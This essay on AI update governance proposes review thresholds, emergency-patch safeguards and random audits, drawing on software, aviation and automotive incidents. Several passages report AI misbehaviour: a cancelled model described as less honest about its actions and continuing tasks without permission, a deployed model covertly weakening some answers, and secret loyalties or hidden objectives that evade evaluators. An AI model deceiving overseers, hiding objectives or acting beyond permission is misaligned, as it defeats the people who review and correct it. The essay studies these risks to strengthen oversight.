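CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update that the company's security software received in 2024. Code changes went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", configuration data that specified which suspicious behaviour the software should look for, went through an automatic validator and then to customers without a staged release.

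CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a faulty update passed the company's checks. In February 2024, the company added a type of detection defined with 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The tests and the first four updates of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new update required a specific value for that input. The validator passed the update because it was written as if the code supplied all 21. The software then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

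CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but the rest took much longer to recover. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online.

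CrowdStrike released the update as part of regular operations, to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and not as an emergency patch. The company had built a fast route for responding to threats and was using it for routine work. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reviewing new weights carefully while letting engineers edit system prompts and filters at will.

CrowdStrike now sends each of these updates to a small group of machines, then to successively larger groups, allowing time to collect data at each stage. If a problem appears, the company restores the previous version. Customers can also choose when and where to install the updates. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the faulty update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

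### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted extremist replies on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which added old instructions to the ones Grok was meant to receive. The old instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's account, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes it.

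xAI says that it normally tests a new model alone and then again with Grok's system prompt and tools. But this update left the model unchanged, and the tests xAI ran before release, if any, did not catch the problem. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

With Grok offline, xAI experimented with the instructions to find which lines were responsible. It deleted the added instructions, simulated the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and introduced extra checks before future releases. Switching Grok off stopped the harm without a hurried patch and gave engineers time to test the repair. A chatbot on a social network is easier to switch off than a model that hospitals or businesses depend on. This account of events comes from xAI, and it doesn't explain why staff took hours to disable Grok after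 they first saw the bad replies.

### Rollbacks in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic reversed or repaired three changes to Claude Code, its programming agent. None of the changes altered a model's weights. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Released | Reversed or repaired | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
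| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A system prompt instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

These faults affected quality rather than safety, but they show how long a bad change can last when nobody knows what is causing the problem. A bug in the second change deleted the model's reasoning repeatedly instead of once, which made Claude forgetful. The bug had passed several human and automated reviews, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. The instruction to give shorter answers had passed weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic immediately reversed the change.

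Anthropic now promises to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises that any change that could make the model less intelligent will go through a waiting period and then a gradual release. An urgent patch would have to skip some of these steps, so somebody should run any skipped tests afterwards.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release, so no rollback was needed. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but also less honest about what it had done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission. The report doesn't establish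 that reducing laziness caused the other problems, although training a model to stop less often could plausibly make it ask less often too. A rushed patch for laziness could have introduced the same faults into a deployed model.

### How regulators handle urgency

The FDA divides security flaws in medical devices by whether the remaining risk to patients is acceptable. If it is, the manufacturer can usually release a patch without the agency's prior review. If it isn't, the manufacturer should fix the flaw as quickly as possible and must normally report it. The FDA does not intend to enforce that reporting duty if four conditions hold:

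- Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm because of the flaw.
- The manufacturer warns customers and identifies any temporary protections within 30 days.
- It tests and distributes a fix within 60 days.
- It belongs to a group that shares information about security threats.

The fix should not add more risk than the original flaw, and the manufacturer must still consider whether the fix needs a new submission. The FDA therefore relaxes its reporting rules but not its testing requirements. The FDA explains that US law also requires manufacturers of connected devices to patch critical flaws "as soon as possible", outside their regular schedule.

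On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive to address a weakness that a software update had introduced in a flight-control computer. The FAA issued its own directive the same day.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) required airlines to replace the L104 version of the computer with L103+ before an affected aircraft's next flight. It allowed airlines to fly an unrepaired aircraft up to three times, without passengers, to reach a place where engineers could do the work. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the directive covered about 6,000 aircraft and that the software fix, essentially a reversal of a recent update, took a few hours at most.

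The FAA normally invites public comments before it adopts such a rule. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), it explains that it had "good cause" to act first because the fault could endanger a flight, and it accepted comments until 19 February 2026. EASA held a consultation in April and in July replaced its emergency directive with one that allowed other suitable computers. Both agencies postponed consultation, but neither asked airlines to install hurriedly written software.

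The EU's code of practice is less flexible. If a deliberate change undermines the safety justification, developers must assess it before release. The assessment cannot be postponed, but the European Commission allows the developer to send the updated safety report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay.

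The code also requires developers to address serious incidents, so a developer with an urgent patch may be required both to act and to wait. Restoring an earlier version could resolve this conflict, because the developer could reuse that version's assessment.

The code does provide for later scrutiny of serious incidents. A developer must send a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. But a patch for a jailbreak that has not yet led to a serious incident would not trigger these reports.

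### Safeguards for an emergency exception

The developer should first restore a reviewed version, because evaluators have already tested it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began rolling back its GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. The developer should restore the old prompt, tools and filters too, since an old model with new settings may be a combination nobody has reviewed. It should also rehearse the rollback. In Cloudflare's December outage, engineers followed an established procedure for switching off a rule but had never used it on that type of rule.

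A rollback doesn't help if the older version has the same fault, as it probably would with a newly discovered jailbreak. In that case, the developer can add a filter that blocks the attack, or withdraw the affected feature. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot force users to return to an older version.

If only a patch will work, it should change as little as possible. A filter aimed at one jailbreak is easier to confine than a fine-tune, which can affect unrelated behaviour. Any supporting change must follow the same rules, because Cloudflare's outage came from a minor change that accompanied the main one. The developer should still run its automatic tests and release the patch to a small group first, even if only for an hour. This would catch crashes and common faults, but a harmful answer to one prompt in 100,000 would probably go unnoticed.

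A second approver can ask whether the emergency is real and whether a rollback would be enough. The approver should come from outside the team that wrote the patch and have the authority to refuse it. A second approver is less useful for finding technical errors, as shown by the Anthropic bug that got through repeated reviews. For a service that runs day and night, someone with this authority must always be on call.

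Permission for an emergency patch should expire automatically unless the patch passes a review. Aviation's allowance of three flights without passengers is a good example of a narrow permission that ends automatically. The developer should decide in advance what happens if the permission expires. Switching off the affected feature is a safer default than returning to the faulty version, which would make the jailbreak usable again.

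The review deadline should depend on the kind of change. Under the earlier illustrative workloads, five working days would be enough for a targeted evaluation of a new filter or prompt, and 20 would be enough for a full review of new weights. Reviewers should run every test the developer skipped and check whether the patch solved the original problem. If they need more time, someone outside the team should have to approve the extension and record the reason.

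Developers should also publish how many emergency changes they make. A count takes little effort to produce and need not reveal how an attack works, although some details may have to wait until the patch is in place. By itself, the count shows only how often a developer uses the exception, and a high number may reflect an unusually large number of attacks that year.

### Data on overuse

To judge whether a developer overuses the exception, outsiders would need the total number of changes as well as the number of emergencies. They would also need to know when the developer discovered each fault, finished the patch and released it. If a patch was ready a week before release, the developer had time for a five-day evaluation. Other warning signs are missed review deadlines, repeated extensions and emergency patches for faults that a rollback would have fixed.

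Failure rates are harder to interpret. Suppose a developer later has to reverse 3 of the 10 emergency changes and 2 of the 40 ordinary changes it made in a year. If both kinds were equally likely to fail, there would be about a 5 percent chance that at least 3 of the 5 failures were emergency changes. Those failures would be some evidence that emergency changes are riskier, but the developer may still have been right to make them. A low failure rate could also mean that the developer was using the exception for easy changes that could have waited.

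An outside assessor could test this more directly by examining the records of a random sample of emergency changes and estimating how much harm each would have allowed had it waited for an ordinary review, using only what the developer knew when it released the patch. If the estimate was usually small, the developer was overusing the exception. These records could also help expose false claims of urgency. The assessor should also sample ordinary changes, because a developer that never uses the exception may be leaving dangerous faults in service.

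## How insiders could use loose thresholds to ship unreviewed changes

Most of the failures described so far involved people who thought or hoped a change was harmless. A review threshold also has to work when an insider knows that a change would fail review and wants to release it anyway. That person can read the rule and shape the change to fit the exemption. A good safety record among exempt changes is therefore a poor guide to what a hostile insider could do with the same exemption.

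### The concern about secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. One route it describes is an AI system with a "secret loyalty", which would appear to serve its users or the institution that deployed it while covertly working for somebody else. Unlike a model with a backdoor, such a system would pursue its controller's interests even in situations nobody had planned for.

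Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the person most likely to make a model secretly loyal, though a senior employee, a government official or a foreign agent could also do it. That person would need to compromise only a few systems, because a company might run its whole AI workforce on copies or variants of one model, and a secretly loyal model that helped with AI research could make its successors loyal too. In the worst case they describe, governments and armies deploy those successors without knowing whom the models are loyal to.

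Most of their argument is about how companies build new models, but a footnote connects it to review thresholds by noting that fine-tuning a widely deployed system could introduce a secret loyalty or remove safeguards. The review before release cannot cover that later update. If the update also falls below the threshold for a new review, any secret loyalty it introduced reaches every user before any evaluator has a reason to look for it.

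Evaluators might miss a hidden objective even if they looked for one. Davidson and colleagues expect outside auditors to have weaker AI tools than the company, and often no access to the model's internals or training data. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked teams to find a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. A review limited to test questions could therefore approve an update with a hidden objective that examining the training data would have exposed.

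### Weak points and remedies

An insider could exploit a review threshold in at least five ways. Each has a remedy, and most remedies take a decision away from the person who wrote the change.

| Weak point | Why it works | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a change minor | The author, or the author's team, classifies the change | Someone independent classifies it or can overrule the label, with random audits of the rest |
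| Splitting a change | Each part stays below the threshold | Measure cumulative change from the last reviewed version |
| Claiming urgency | The emergency route skips the review | Permission expires unless the patch passes a later review |
| Choosing the reference version or the tests | A favourable comparison hides the difference | Fix the reference version in the rule, and let outsiders choose some of the tests and keep them hidden |
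| Using prompts or settings | The rule covers only the weights | Define the reviewed model as the whole configuration, and check that this is what users get |

How easily an insider could avoid review depends on the type of threshold. Thresholds based on compute or capability are the easiest to avoid, because an insider could give a model a secret loyalty without using much compute or making the model more capable. The EU code's test is better in principle, because a secret loyalty would plainly undermine the justification for releasing a model. But the developer has to act only when it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been undermined, and the person who knows most about the change would be hiding it. A plan approved in advance is harder to exploit, since the change would have to resemble a planned modification and pass fixed tests. Even if a developer reviews every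 change, an insider can try to get a change assigned to the lightest level of review.

Davidson and colleagues propose several controls on the development process. Different teams would write the specification of how the model should behave, turn it into training data, and train the model, so that nobody controlled every stage. Several people would review all the code. Davidson and colleagues expect a sophisticated loyalty to need very specific code, which a reviewer might notice, although two people could conspire to write and approve it.

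The company would also record a hash of the weights right after training and store it in several safe places. Regular checks against this hash would expose secret tampering, but not a harmful update that was labelled "minor" and went through the normal process, because every legitimate update changes the hash too. The company therefore needs a record of what each update was for, who approved it and which tests it passed.

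### Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025

Employees of xAI twice changed Grok's instructions without approval, according to the company. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI apparently had a review process at the time.

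Babuschkin thought the episode showed that the system was working, because users could see the prompt and had found the problem. Three months later, in May, someone changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give what xAI called "a specific response on a political topic". Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee, said the edit had violated its policies, and acknowledged that its code review process had been "circumvented".

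This time xAI announced three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

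The second control is the most important because it is the only one that could stop an edit before it reaches users. The other two help people notice an edit afterwards, which was easy in May. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told reporters that somebody seemed to have hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If she was right, a more careful edit, confined to questions about South Africa, could have stayed in place much longer.

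Publishing prompts also helps only if the published text matches the text in use. After Grok's extremist posts that July, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended an automatic update with each release. By November, xAI had published prompts for several versions of Grok, including the bot on X, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute found no published prompts for the leading models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

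Both edits were plain instructions with a fixed effect, not secret loyalties in Davidson and colleagues' sense, and the accounts of who made them come from xAI. But they show that one employee could change what a widely used chatbot said about politics without altering its weights. A threshold that doesn't cover system prompt changes would have exempted both edits from review even if everyone had followed the rules.

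### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen employees deceived regulators about diesel cars that had been through an official review. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year and test group. The manufacturer had to submit results from published test procedures and describe every device that could alter the emissions controls. The EPA would not certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens those controls in normal driving without an accepted reason.

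In a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its employees had agreed to deceive American regulators and customers from about May 2006 to November 2015. Supervisors had realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. At least six supervisors, all below the company's management board, knew that the cars exceeded the limits and used software to cheat the tests.

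The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment*, which charged six individuals, alleges that the software recognised the standard driving pattern regulators used. It alleges that the car met the limits during tests but sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount on the road. It also alleges that some employees had raised concerns in 2006 but the project went ahead, and that a second generation of the engine, launched in about 2011, contained cheating software too.

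In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. According to the indictment, they explained this to two supervisors, who both encouraged further concealment.

Outsiders exposed the scheme. Researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars' emissions on the road differed from those in tests, and regulators then confronted Volkswagen (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The company first denied using a defeat device, then admitted it in September 2015. The scheme involved nearly 600,000 vehicles in the United States, and Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the charges also included obstruction of justice for destroying documents. That is a reason to store an AI developer's change records where the people whose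 actions are recorded cannot delete them.

Volkswagen's cars passed certification for every model year, so the company did not need a loose threshold. Reviewing more changes would not be enough to stop a determined insider who can predict the tests. Reviewers also need to compare what a product does in the test with what it does in use, as the university researchers did. For an AI model, auditors could use the method described earlier to compare samples of answers from the public service with those from a stored copy of the reviewed version, although they would probably miss a change that affects only a few rare requests.

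### Controls on senior insiders

Ordinary security rules are least effective against the people who can grant exceptions to them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses this in its industry-wide recommendations for when AI could replace a developer's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated research progress. The developer should then have a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. The argument should cover unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

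Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For its own operations, it plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to analyse them, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". The AI would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training data or processes that conflict with the public document describing how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic counts AI systems among the insiders to watch, because AI agents with engineering access can also alter safeguards.

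Such logs would be useful against an engineer who mislabels an update. They would constrain a chief executive only if someone who does not answer to the executive could read and act on them. Otherwise they could strengthen the executive's position by revealing which employees were raising concerns.

Under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when it depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers.

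Anthropic gives its staff ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, and any employee can report a breach anonymously. A breach report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer must also go to a board member, but that clause does not mention the chief executive. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many internal safeguards. They put more trust in measures that a leader cannot remove alone, such as government oversight.

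### Random audits of minor changes

An independent body could audit a random sample of the changes that a developer has classed as minor. If auditors examine a share a of these changes and an insider's scheme needs k harmful ones, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

| Harmful changes the scheme needs | 10% audited | 30% audited | 50% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
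| 2 | 19% | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |

If auditors check 10 percent of changes at random, they have a 10 percent chance of catching a single bad change and a 41 percent chance of catching at least one change in a scheme that needs five. If they check 30 percent, the chance of catching the five-change scheme rises to 83 percent. Random audits therefore work much better against a scheme that needs many changes than against one well-hidden update.

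These figures assume that every audit recognises a bad change and that nobody can influence which changes the auditors select. The first assumption is optimistic. If each audit has an independent 50 percent chance of recognising a bad change, the 83 percent falls to 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent. The audits also may not be independent. If all five changes use the same method of concealment, and there is a 50 percent chance that the auditors' tools cannot detect that method at all, the figure is half of 83 percent, or about 42 percent.

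An insider who splits a harmful change into more parts gives auditors more chances to select one, but also makes each part look less harmful. When auditors select a change, they should therefore also examine the cumulative change since the last review.

The developer should submit its list of minor changes, with a hash of each changed file, before someone outside the company draws the sample for audit. An insider who knew the sample in advance could wait to ship a change until a week when nobody would check it. The auditors may reasonably examine riskier kinds of change more often, such as new weights for an agent with many permissions. But every kind of change needs some chance of selection, or insiders will learn which kind is never checked.

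The prospect of an audit may also deter people. Suppose an insider gains G from a change that goes unnoticed and loses L if auditors catch it. Trying it is a bad bet if

L / G > (1 − a) / a.

To deter an insider, the loss from being caught must be more than nine times the gain at an audit rate of 10 percent, and more than 2.3 times the gain at 30 percent. A modest audit rate may be enough to deter an employee who wants to tilt a chatbot's political answers, because they have little to gain and could lose their job, but neither rate would deter someone hoping to take control of a country.

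In the earlier example, 40 of the developer's 50 changes a year went through only an automatic test suite. Auditing 10 percent of those 40, at five working days each, would take 20 days a year, and auditing 30 percent would take 60. The review team had about 110 days to spare, before accounting for time spent on false alarms. These audits would add little work for a company that already keeps good records.

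### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sceptics can point out that nobody has publicly documented a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model. Even Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that inserting one into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. They said that existing deception by models was basic and easy to discover, and that training a model to deceive took a lot of technical work. They expected this to change as AI systems took over AI research, because one person could then have the work done without human colleagues.

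Many people also watch deployed models for changes. Users found Grok's February instruction, and the May edit was obvious to anyone who used the bot. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that quietly weakened its answers to requests about developing frontier AI. This was company policy, not insider misuse, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the model's system card. Critics objected to the disclosed restriction within hours. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible to users, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

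The remaining objection is that mistrusting staff harms their work. Engineers who need several signatures for a routine fix will work more slowly, and people who feel watched may be less willing to admit mistakes. Fine-tuning is also an everyday part of researchers' work, so controls on it would affect far more honest people than dishonest ones. Davidson and colleagues accept that many of their proposed measures would reduce productivity, and that a court could order a company to hand over its logs.

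The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because critics learned of the restriction from Anthropic's own 319-page system card, and an insider with something to hide would have left it out. Goldman reports that the company estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, by the earlier formula for rare behaviour, an outsider would need about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request, and would then have to recognise that the answer was deliberately poor.

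Volkswagen is a better test of whether colleagues speak up. Several supervisors and other employees knew about the cheating, and it still lasted about nine years. But the deception helped the whole company sell cars, which gave employees a shared reason to stay silent. If colleagues found out that a model was secretly loyal to one executive, they would have much less reason to protect the secret, so exposure would be more likely than it was at Volkswagen.

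The lack of known cases is also hard to interpret, since a successful secret loyalty would remain unknown. Sceptics can fairly answer that the same reasoning would justify fear of any hidden threat, however unlikely. A developer can adopt the cheaper controls without resolving this, because a complete list of changes, a second reviewer and random audits would also catch honest mistakes, which are certainly common. Close surveillance of staff is harder to justify, because it mainly helps if there is a malicious insider.

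### Testing whether an insider could succeed

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies have a team try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. The board could authorise the exercise without telling the ordinary reviewers. The team would plant a harmless trait in an update, such as a preference for a fictitious company, then try to get the update through the normal release process, stopping just before public release. The results would show whether anyone noticed, at what stage, and whether they reported it to someone who could act.

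The exercise should vary the authority of the person making the change. If reviewers stopped updates from an ordinary engineer but approved the same updates when a senior executive asked for them, that would strongly support controls that bind the chief executive. If they stopped both, the sceptics' confidence in colleagues would seem much more justified. The exercise would need many attempts, because even if reviewers stopped all of 20, the true share that got through could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

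Outside auditors could also check whether unapproved changes already happen, by comparing the weights, prompts and settings in service on randomly chosen dates with the developer's approval records. A mismatch would show that a change can reach users without approval, which is the part of the concern that sceptics and believers can most easily settle. It would not prove a secret loyalty, since most mismatches would probably come from carelessness, as many of the earlier failures did. The auditors could then examine the unapproved changes, with access to the training data and the people who made the changes.
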